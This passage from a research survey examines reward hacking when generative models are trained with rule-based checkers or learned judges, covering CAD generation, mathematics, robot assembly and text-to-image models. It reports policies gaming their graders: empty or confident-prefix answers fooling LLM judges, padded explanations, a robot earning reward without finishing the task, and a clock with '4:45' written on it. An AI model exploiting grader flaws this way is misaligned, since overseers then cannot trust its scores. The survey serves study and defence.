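The learning rate is another possible cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best rate for DPO. They recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and give 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the default for DPO in models with 8 billion parameters. CAD-Judge's preference stage used 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the pairwise runs used DPO at the same rate, it may have been about ten times too high. Too high a rate can make both good and bad outputs less likely, which would fit the rise in invalid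 programs.

The pairwise runs may also have lacked the alternating supervised rounds that kept CADFusion's outputs valid. Zhou and colleagues don't describe any, so the GPT-4o row may not represent CADFusion's full method.

Zhou and colleagues do not report the experiment that would separate these explanations. They could have asked GPT-4o to score each output, applied a threshold to the scores and trained with KTO on the resulting labels. If that policy had also done badly, the judge would probably be the cause, whereas a good result would mean the problem was in the pairs or the settings.

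### Does the comparison show less reward hacking?

Zhou and colleagues say that VLM judges may introduce reward hacking, but they do not measure it. Measuring it would require showing that GPT-4o's scores rose during training while the parts got worse. They report only that the parts got worse, which could equally result from noisy labels or a poor learning rate. In *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection*, Haag, Kaçan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite CAD-Judge as a source for the gaming of VLM judges.

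The evaluation also favours the checker, because CAD-Judge trains on Chamfer distance and reports it as the main result. The test parts are new, so memorisation can't explain the gain, but an error that the distance misses in training won't show up in the results either. Zhou and colleagues did not ask people to rank the parts, and no VLM outside the training loop scored them.

CAD-Judge does report two measures that depend less on the training signal. One is an F1 score, which is 1 when the lines, arcs, circles or extrusions in the output all match those in the reference program, and the other is the share of invalid outputs. This table compares the model before and after preference training, with no retries at test time.

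| Measure | Supervised only | With good/bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance × 1,000 | 56.60 | 52.96 |
| Line F1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Arc F1 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Circle F1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Invalid outputs | 3.07% | 3.23% |

The F1 scores hardly change, so the policy draws much the same kinds of curves as before, and most of the gain must come from better sizes and positions. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The improvement is real, since a policy that was only exploiting the distance would probably have lost some accuracy elsewhere.

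Validity did not improve, even though the grader labels every program that fails to compile as bad, which CADFusion's preference pairs do not. There may have been too few such programs to matter. At a failure rate of 3%, one output for each of the 6,850 validation descriptions gives only about 210 failures. Small differences in validity are also unreliable. In the retry experiment, apparently the same model with no retries had 2.62% invalid outputs, compared with 3.23% here.

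Human judgments suggest that replacing a VLM with a Chamfer distance would not by itself bring grades closer to what users want. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several graders with the majority verdict of five annotators on 125 generated parts. They measured how often each grader scored a randomly chosen accepted part above a randomly chosen rejected one, where 50% is chance. The Chamfer distance reached 67.4% and a VLM judge 68%. A set of small programs that test each requirement in the prompt reached 84.8%.

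Mallis and colleagues attribute the weakness of the distance to loose prompts, which many different parts can satisfy. CAD-Judge's results fit this explanation. Its mean distance was 4.66 with expert descriptions that spell out the construction, and 52.55 with the less detailed descriptions used in the experiments above. Some of that increase must reflect real mistakes, but some may come from parts that fit the description but differ from the reference, which the grader also labels bad.

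### Results on other datasets

Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on CADPrompt and Fusion360 without further training. CADPrompt has 200 DeepCAD parts with instructions written by experts, and Fusion360 has 1,725 test parts with harder designs. The researchers compared CAD-Judge with Text2CAD and with CADmium, a code-generating language model fine-tuned on CAD command sequences.

| Dataset | System | Median distance × 1,000 | Arc F1 | Invalid outputs |
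|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADPrompt | Text2CAD | 127.70 | 0.00 | 1.57% |
| CADPrompt | CADmium | 116.75 | 0.22 | 6.28% |
| CADPrompt | CAD-Judge | 42.69 | 0.15 | 2.55% |
| Fusion360 | Text2CAD | 157.06 | 0.14 | 3.57% |
| Fusion360 | CADmium | 76.05 | 0.71 | 12.58% |
| Fusion360 | CAD-Judge | 72.83 | 0.61 | 8.16% |

CAD-Judge had the lowest median distance on both datasets, by a wide margin on CADPrompt and a narrow one on Fusion360. CADmium matched the reference arcs better than CAD-Judge on both datasets, and the lines better on Fusion360 (0.84 against 0.81). Text2CAD had the fewest invalid outputs on both. It produced about two fewer than CAD-Judge out of 200 parts on CADPrompt, and about 80 fewer on Fusion360.

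Text2CAD's low invalidity ratio is a poor guide to its usefulness. When Mallis and colleagues tested it on a benchmark built from CADPrompt, at most 1.5% of its programs failed to run. But with the shorter prompts only 8.5% of its parts passed every test, and with the detailed prompts only 2.5% did.

All three systems did much worse here than CAD-Judge did on its own test set, where its median was 0.62. CADPrompt's parts also come from DeepCAD and differ mainly in the language used to describe them, so the drop on CADPrompt suggests that the model had learned to follow one style of description.

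Zhou and colleagues do not report the supervised-only model's results on either dataset, so these results can't show whether the checker helped or hurt outside the training data. That comparison would be a useful test for reward hacking, since a policy that has learned a grader's quirks may lose its advantage when the requests change.

### The suspected arc shortcut

Zhou and colleagues suspect that their checker caused the weak arc scores. They suggest that complex arcs are risky under a rule-based grader, so the policy learns to use lines and circles instead and still gets a small distance.

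For example, suppose the plate has rounded corners with a radius of 5 millimetres, and the policy cuts each corner off with a straight line. No point on the new edge is more than about 1.5 millimetres from the old one, and the corners are a tiny part of the surface, so the four substitutions together add only about 0.05 square millimetres to the Chamfer distance. That is roughly a fifteenth of the penalty for making the plate 1 millimetre too thick. A badly drawn arc risks a much larger penalty, because it may leave the outline open, and then the program fails to compile and receives a bad label.

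The published scores don't confirm that the policy took this shortcut. On DeepCAD, arc F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.47 after preference training, and to 0.49 with a retry at test time. If the checker had taught the policy to avoid arcs, these scores should have fallen. The suspicion comes from comparing CAD-Judge with CADmium, and the two differ in much more than their graders. The supervised model was already poor at arcs before preference training, so the weakness may have come from supervised training.

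The shortcut could still exist on harder parts. Counting arcs on Fusion360 before and after preference training would settle the question there.

### Later systems and other rewards

Zhou and colleagues presented CAD-Judge at ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference. No independent group appears to have repeated its comparison of labelling methods. Other systems have used similar geometric rewards in different ways.

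CAD-Judge's closest competitor in its main results is *CAD-Coder* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which came out three months earlier. *CAD-Coder* used the same distance formula but trained with GRPO on a graded reward. A part with a distance below 0.00001 gets a reward of 1. The reward then falls linearly to 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, and is 0 for larger distances or programs that fail to run. On expert descriptions, CAD-Coder had a mean distance of 6.54 and CAD-Judge 4.66. The systems also differ in base model and output language, so the gap does not show which reward is better.

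A graded reward keeps information that a threshold discards, but this one is lenient. If Guan and colleagues scale parts in the same way, a part with typical gaps of 16% of its length still gets a reward of about 0.90. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has four perfect parts, three of these rough ones and one program that fails. Under GRPO, the advantages are about +0.5 for the perfect parts, +0.2 for the rough ones and −2.6 for the failure. Training then also reinforces the rough parts, which a strict threshold would have labelled bad.

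*ReCAD* replaces the Chamfer distance with volume overlap, measured after the two parts are aligned as well as possible, and adds a measure of feature similarity. This reward also needs a reference part.

*RA-CAD* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward term that could discourage the arc shortcut. The reward weights e^(−CD) at 0.9 and the average F1 for lines, arcs and circles at 0.1. A policy that drops every arc can lose up to a third of the F1 term, or about 0.033, which is far more than it would lose through the distance term for cutting the corners. But F1, like supervised training, can penalise a program that differs from the reference yet builds an identical part.

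RA-CAD's arc F1 was 82.99 out of 100 on CADFusion's dataset, compared with 80.72 for CADFusion. On Text2CAD's dataset it was 73.11, compared with 73.65. Yan and colleagues did not train a version without the F1 term, so the term's effect on arcs is unknown. They also did not compare RA-CAD with CAD-Judge.

RA-CAD extends CAD-Judge's other idea, the retry after an error. The policy runs its program, writes a critique of the result and either accepts it or tries again, for up to five rounds. GRPO trains the critiques along with the programs. On CADFusion's dataset, 18.82% of outputs were invalid with this loop but no reinforcement learning, 11.46% with reinforcement learning but only one attempt and no critique, and 1.05% with both. CAD-Judge's retries may therefore have achieved little partly because the model had not been trained to use the error messages.

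### Grading without a reference part

At test time, other outputs from the same model can partly substitute for the missing reference. Haag and colleagues sample several programs for a prompt, compile them and keep the part with the smallest average distance to the others. On sets of six candidates from an earlier system, this gave an average error of 0.0610, compared with 0.0627 for that system's own model-based ranking and 0.0631 for a random choice. These errors are Chamfer distances computed without squaring, so they are not comparable with CAD-Judge's. The method fails if most candidates share a mistake, because it then tends to pick a part with that mistake. It also rescales the parts before comparing them, so a part of the wrong overall size can be chosen.

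Another option is to use requirement tests, which agreed best with people in the study by Mallis and colleagues. A language model reads the prompt and writes about 15 short programs that check, for example, that the part is a single solid or has four holes. These tests don't compare the part with a reference, so any design that meets the requirements can pass. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own tests while designing a part and used the results to revise it. With both the test results and measurements of the intermediate geometry, the share of parts that passed the benchmark's separate tests rose from 71.5% to 81.0% on the shorter prompts and from 58.0% to 62.5% on the detailed ones.

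Mallis and colleagues did not use the tests as a training reward. Building a reliable set of tests still requires a reference part, because the pipeline checks that the tests accept the correct part and reject deliberately damaged versions of it. After this refinement, the tests still missed 27% of new damaged parts for the shorter prompts and 21% for the detailed ones. A policy trained on these tests could exploit those gaps.

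## Mathematics and robot assembly: testing learned graders where the true answer is known

Zhou and colleagues suspected reward hacking but did not measure it. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot reveal reward hacking, so measuring it requires comparing the grader's scores with the truth or with a stronger check. Mathematics problems with known answers allow this comparison, as does a robot simulator, which records whether the robot has finished its task.

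### Correct answers that checkers reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared checkers with learned judges on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Both kinds of grader receive the known answer and decide whether the policy's final answer matches it. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label each as a match or not. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

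More than 99% of the answers that three widely used checkers accepted were right. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. On general science questions, more than 40% of correct answers were rejected. A checker may not recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same time. Stronger models had more correct answers rejected, because they solve harder problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

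*TinyV* (2025) examines how such errors affect training. If the checker rejects every rollout in a group, GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt, even if some of the rollouts were correct. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Training with the checker alone ended at a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a small learned judge rechecked rejected answers. The judge added only 6% to the time per step.

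### A better judge that did worse in training

Huang and colleagues tried the same arrangement. A checker graded each answer first, and a learned judge saw only the answers that the checker had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. With the checker alone, the trained model's best average accuracy on six benchmarks was 55.0%. Adding an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge raised this to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%.

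The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers that the checker had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. Despite these gains, the policy learned to exploit the judge during training by answering with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's grades did not, and towards the end of training those grades fell steeply. The policy's best checkpoint reached 55.6%, hardly better than with the checker alone.

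This was possible because an answer earned the reward if either grader accepted it, so the judge could still accept a "{" that the checker had correctly rejected. If an output must instead pass every test, one rejection is enough to deny the reward. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) grades software agents that operate phone apps in this way. Its grader matches fields such as IDs exactly, uses a language model only for flexible text, and requires every necessary action to pass. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. However, those runs were a fixed set, so the result does not show whether the grader would stay this accurate in training.

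Huang and colleagues also attacked a range of judges directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows results for two of these kinds on the three judges they used in training. "Confident prefix" answers open with a claim to be correct.

| Judge | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts a confident prefix | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 23.6% | 21.7% | Not exploited |
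| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 35.0% | Exploited from about step 450 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.2% | Not exploited |

The off-the-shelf judge accepted about a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a training run without exploitation is little evidence of how the same judge would perform with a stronger policy.

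xVerify is better evidence that a learned judge can hold up. It resisted the direct attacks, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades from start to finish. It is a discriminative judge, meaning that it gives its verdict at once, while the other two write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think that reasoning gives the policy something to steer, and that training on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant wording.

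### Empty answers and large judges

Larger judges have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model. During the run, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Solution", so its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge accepted these phrases even though its prompt contained the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

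Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and several opening phrases, to a range of judges. These are the false-positive rates on one of their five datasets, a mixture of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over ten empty answers | Worst empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
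| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion one, so a larger grader was not necessarily harder to fool. The newer commercial models in the table did much better, but a policy in training needs to find only one phrase that fools the grader.

The rates also depend on how the judge is set up. In the attacks by Huang and colleagues, the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of worthless answers on average, but their judges reasoned before answering, and the prompts and problems also differed. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zhao and colleagues found it an unreliable defence. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, helped substantially.

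Master-RM, in the last row, is their proposed fix. They took 20,000 training questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000. An earlier judge was trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, so comparing the two shows the effect of the additions. On a dataset of open-ended questions, the earlier judge accepted "Thought process:" as correct 10.9% of the time, while Master-RM-7B accepted it 2.0% of the time. Master-RM-7B still agreed with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90).

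Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed answers. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, tried a similar defence during GRPO. Fine-tuning their judge on the tokens it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses they had seen without it. Another search then found new tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

These results complicate the explanation for xVerify's success. Answering yes or no immediately does not by itself make a judge safe, since an untrained Qwen2.5-72B did so and accepted blank spaces. Training is not enough either, since the fine-tuned judge that reasoned first failed. xVerify and Master-RM are both trained on labelled verdicts and answer immediately, but these two factors were not varied separately in these studies.

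### A robot that earned reward without assembling anything

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested a VLM judge on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The VLM judged from images whether the arm had succeeded, and the policy learned only from those verdicts. The simulator recorded true success separately. Over five training runs, the VLM's reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

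The VLM missed some real successes and tended to classify attempts as successful too early, for example when the arm had only lifted the nut. The policy could therefore get the reward more easily than by finishing the task, and it did so without producing any text for the judge to read.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instructions before training starts and leaves the judge itself unchanged. It needs a few expert demonstrations, typically three to ten, labelled to show when the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished attempt. A second VLM looks at the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on

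TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly accepts. This repeats for 100 steps.

The formula puts nearly all its weight on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the judge reject every clip scores 1.00, even though it would give the policy nothing to learn from. An instruction that lets the judge recognise every success but wrongly accept 2% of the unfinished clips scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches a reject-everything instruction, so they run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

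With the rewritten instructions, policies learned better on a range of simulated tasks than with other VLM rewards. The method also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, using 20 demonstrations and no hand-written reward. However, every failure in the demonstrations is an unfinished version of an expert's success. Such failures are suited to correcting a judge that marks success too early, but they may do little about unusual positions that only a policy in training would reach.

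### Why DeepSeek kept learned judges out of reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek used only checkers when it trained models to reason. Its researchers had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large training runs, and retraining those reward models would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process. The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on checks of the answer and its format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

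The checks covered little else, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a checker that measured the share of words in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. The company also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, because no program could check those.

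In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards from these judges for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. A supplement to the later version of the paper documents the problem. This choice reflects a developer's experience with its own judges, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it shows that a large developer limited its use of a learned judge and still kept it.

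### Random errors and errors the policy can reach

The policies in these experiments exploited errors that they could reproduce at will. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systematic errors from random ones. A systematic error depends on the question and the output, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it, and its rate changes as the policy learns. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, so their rate stays the same throughout training.

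To compare them, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and planted known errors, including the "python" error described earlier, in an otherwise exact checker. Gupta and Joshi report the accuracies below, which compare with 85.6% for the exact checker.

| Planted error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
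| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Rose, then stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

The two words had different effects because they led to different habits. The policy put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the result, and training then reinforced the invented calculation.

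The checker that accepted near misses resembles CAD-Judge's distance threshold. Within about 50 steps, almost every wrong answer fell inside the tolerance. The checker then accepted nearly every rollout, so more exact answers earned little extra reward.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one case, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse. Another accepted errors on both sides, and so made more mistakes, but caused only a plateau. The outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how strongly training favoured outputs that contained it. A trigger that worked only half the time did not increase reward enough for the policy to learn it.

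Gupta and Joshi report that when they used the exact checker on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Why false positives usually cost more

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show theoretically that when a grader's errors are random, the direction of learning depends on J, which is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. The policy improves if J is above zero, learns nothing at zero and gets worse below it, so the two kinds of error count equally. But when they trained on programming problems with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

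One possible reason is that GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts are correct. A strict checker accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while a lenient one accepts 90% and 60%. J is 0.3 for both. The strict checker accepts 13 rollouts, and the lenient one accepts 63, of which 54 are wrong. After the division, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by about 0.89 with the strict checker and 0.62 with the lenient one.

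If 90 of the 100 rollouts are correct, the two figures are reversed, and false negatives become the more harmful error. That might explain an apparent exception. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found random false negatives more harmful on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that many models already solve.

The difference between false negatives and false positives is larger when the errors are systematic. A policy that learns to avoid a false negative usually still has to be correct, unlike one that exploits a false positive. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy dropped the formatting mark, or answered in Chinese when the checker rejected English. But a policy can't always avoid a false negative by rephrasing. Gupta and Joshi note that accuracy reached a plateau when a checker rejected correct answers across a whole area. A CAD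 policy is in a similar position when a reference comparison rejects every good bracket except one.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also used an exact checker to find every rollout's true score. Its policy had to name the facts that led an access-control system to allow or block a request. One degraded checker tested only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The policy learned to add unnecessary facts, in one case naming eight where three mattered. The degraded checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

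Over 13 training runs, graders that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too harshly, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy. Ranking error here is how often the grader prefers the worse of two explanations. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

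That comparison is per unit of error, and harsh graders can do as much total harm if they make enough mistakes. When the checker misread each fact with a probability of 15%, it scored explanations too low on average, and the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, compared with 0.667 and 0.639 in the padding runs.

A learned judge also did well in this study. A small Claude model replaced the program that identified which facts each explanation named, and the policy trained with it had a true score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for exact rewards. The judge had a narrow task, and a test before training had shown that it rarely ranked explanations in the wrong order.

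### From text answers to images

The exploits in the mathematics experiments would mostly fail in CAD, because a CAD policy's output is compiled and rendered before a VLM judges it, whereas a text policy's output goes directly into the judge's prompt. A lone "{" builds no part to render, and a code comment praising the design does not appear in the image. This protection is weaker when the judge also receives the code, as in CADSmith, or when the output can contain visible text.

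The robot experiment shows that a policy can exploit a judge without using words. The policy only had to lift the nut, because the VLM mistook this intermediate stage for the finished task. A hole that stops just short of the far face is a similar near miss, and a policy can repeat that error on every part.

Judging CAD parts may also be harder for a VLM than judging answers was for the text judges. The text judges were given the correct answer and still accepted blank spaces, while a VLM usually has only the user's description and a few views of the part. The same defences may work for a VLM, though. A developer could train it on flawed renders labelled as wrong, as Zhao and colleagues did with opening sentences, and have it give its verdict without writing comments first. The mathematics results don't show whether that would work on images.

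Developers could measure the problem in CAD much as Huang and colleagues did in mathematics. CADFusion's training descriptions came with reference parts, so Wang and colleagues could have recorded each rollout's Chamfer distance alongside its VLM score. The distance is only a rough guide to quality, but if the VLM's scores had kept rising while the distances grew, they would have had reason to stop training and inspect the parts.

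## Text-to-image models: rewards where nothing can be compiled

Most image generators produce pixels without writing a program first. Every grid of colour values is a valid image, even random static, so a validity check would pass everything. Comparing the output with a reference image is rarely suitable either, since thousands of different pictures fit a prompt like "a photo of a cow".

Developers still train these models with GRPO. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. Normally, the starting noise fully determines the picture. GRPO needs varied outputs and a probability for each step, so *Flow-GRPO* adds a little fresh noise at every step without changing the overall distribution of images. It also cuts the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training to reduce the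 compute each rollout takes. The grader scores only the finished image.

### What stands in for a compiler

PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are preference models made by further training CLIP, which measures how well an image fits a text, on people's choices between images. Each gives an image a single score that combines visual appeal with faithfulness to the prompt. A VLM's score on a yes/no question, such as whether the image matches the prompt, can also serve as the reward.

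A third group of rewards looks more like a checker. GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, uses an object detector to find the objects in an image, and a program then compares them with the prompt. For counting, Liu and colleagues use the reward

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects detected and N_ref the number requested. If the prompt asks for four apples and the detector finds five, the reward is 0.75. For colours and positions, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

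For prompts that ask for a sign with certain words on it, an optical character recognition (OCR) model reads the image. The reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the text it read into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. A sign that says "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" gets 0.75.

Researchers often call these rewards verifiable. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) does so while noting that the text reward relies on an OCR model. The arithmetic is exact, but it uses the outputs of trained models, which can be wrong. The formula counts an apple if the detector mistakes a half-melted shape for one, and a misspelt sign receives the full reward if the OCR model reads a malformed F as an E. A policy can therefore exploit errors in the detector or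 the OCR model even though the rule has no loophole.

### Artifacts under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of reward in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, ORM (a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

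Each policy improved mainly on measures similar to its own reward. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and that run's measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower scores for aesthetics and human preference. The combined reward gave steadier results, but the colours were still unrealistic.

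Structural artifacts appeared under all four rewards. The images included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out whether the rewards could detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, both images came from the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. This table shows how often each grader gave the clean image the higher score.

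| Grader | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, probably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. Under GRPO, a tie does not train the policy to avoid the defect. When the detector's scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. HPS was little better than chance at picking the clean image, and Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image is, gave the flawed image a higher score in 58% of pairs.

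Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as the remedy. The reward comes from asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. It equals the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The VLM needs no training. Instead, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question to separate clean images from flawed ones in a set of about 200. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

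They added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards used to train Janus-Pro, in both its 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. GPT-4o then rated the realism of the images these models generated for WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
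| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, most for the larger model trained on HPS. It usually also improved the match with the prompt slightly. The aesthetic rating of HPS-trained models fell, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the smaller one, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. On a second benchmark, the gains in perceived quality were much smaller. Both benchmarks use models as judges, so the results don't show whether people would see the same improvement. ArtifactReward is also a learned judge, and it preferred the flawed image in about one pair in five, so a policy could exploit its errors.

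The table also casts some doubt on the claim that all four rewards caused hacking. Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking requires true quality to fall below the starting model's, but the smaller model's realism rose above its starting level under every reward, even without ArtifactReward. The clearest case of hacking is the larger model trained on HPS, which lost both realism and consistency with the prompt. In most of the other runs, the evidence better supports the weaker claim that the rewards failed to remove artifacts.

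### What text and counting rewards did to image quality

In Flow-GRPO, training raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Training and testing used the same detector and OCR formula, so any grading error that the policy had learned to exploit would also have counted as a success in the test.

Liu and colleagues therefore checked image quality separately on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. They found almost no change in Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward or UnifiedReward, and concluded that very little reward hacking had occurred. But in the table of image pairs above, Aesthetic Score and DeQA did no better than chance at preferring clean images, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward were right about two thirds of the time if ties count as half. So stable scores on these measures are weak evidence that the images had no new structural defects.

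Human comparisons were less favourable. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had 12 expert evaluators compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training with Flow-GRPO. With PickScore as the reward, image quality got worse. With the OCR reward, both quality and aesthetics got worse, even though text accuracy rose from 58% to 91%.

These findings may not contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because the two groups probably ran Flow-GRPO differently. Liu and colleagues recommend a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Mao and colleagues probably left this penalty out of their main version, because they list a version with it separately, and that version reached only 80% text accuracy.

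Mao and colleagues also trained Adv-GRPO, a system that uses reference images to keep the reward aligned with image quality. With PickScore as the reward, evaluators preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's for quality in 70% of comparisons (the paper's introduction gives this figure for aesthetics instead). With the OCR reward, they preferred its images for aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons. Both systems had 91% text accuracy, so the OCR reward did not reflect the difference in aesthetics that evaluators saw.

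There is less evidence about object counts. Mao and colleagues did not report a human comparison for Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval's rewards. The closest evidence comes from Hong and colleagues' Grounding DINO run, in which scenes became simpler and less varied as the detector's score rose.

### A clock with the time written on it

Questions put to a VLM can also have loopholes. Sabour and colleagues tried to generate a picture of an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, a request that image generators often get wrong. Their search repeatedly previewed the finished picture, adjusted the unfinished one to make a VLM more likely to answer "yes" to "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", and kept the best candidates. It produced a clock with its hands at the wrong time and "4:45" written on its face, and the VLM gave it a high score.

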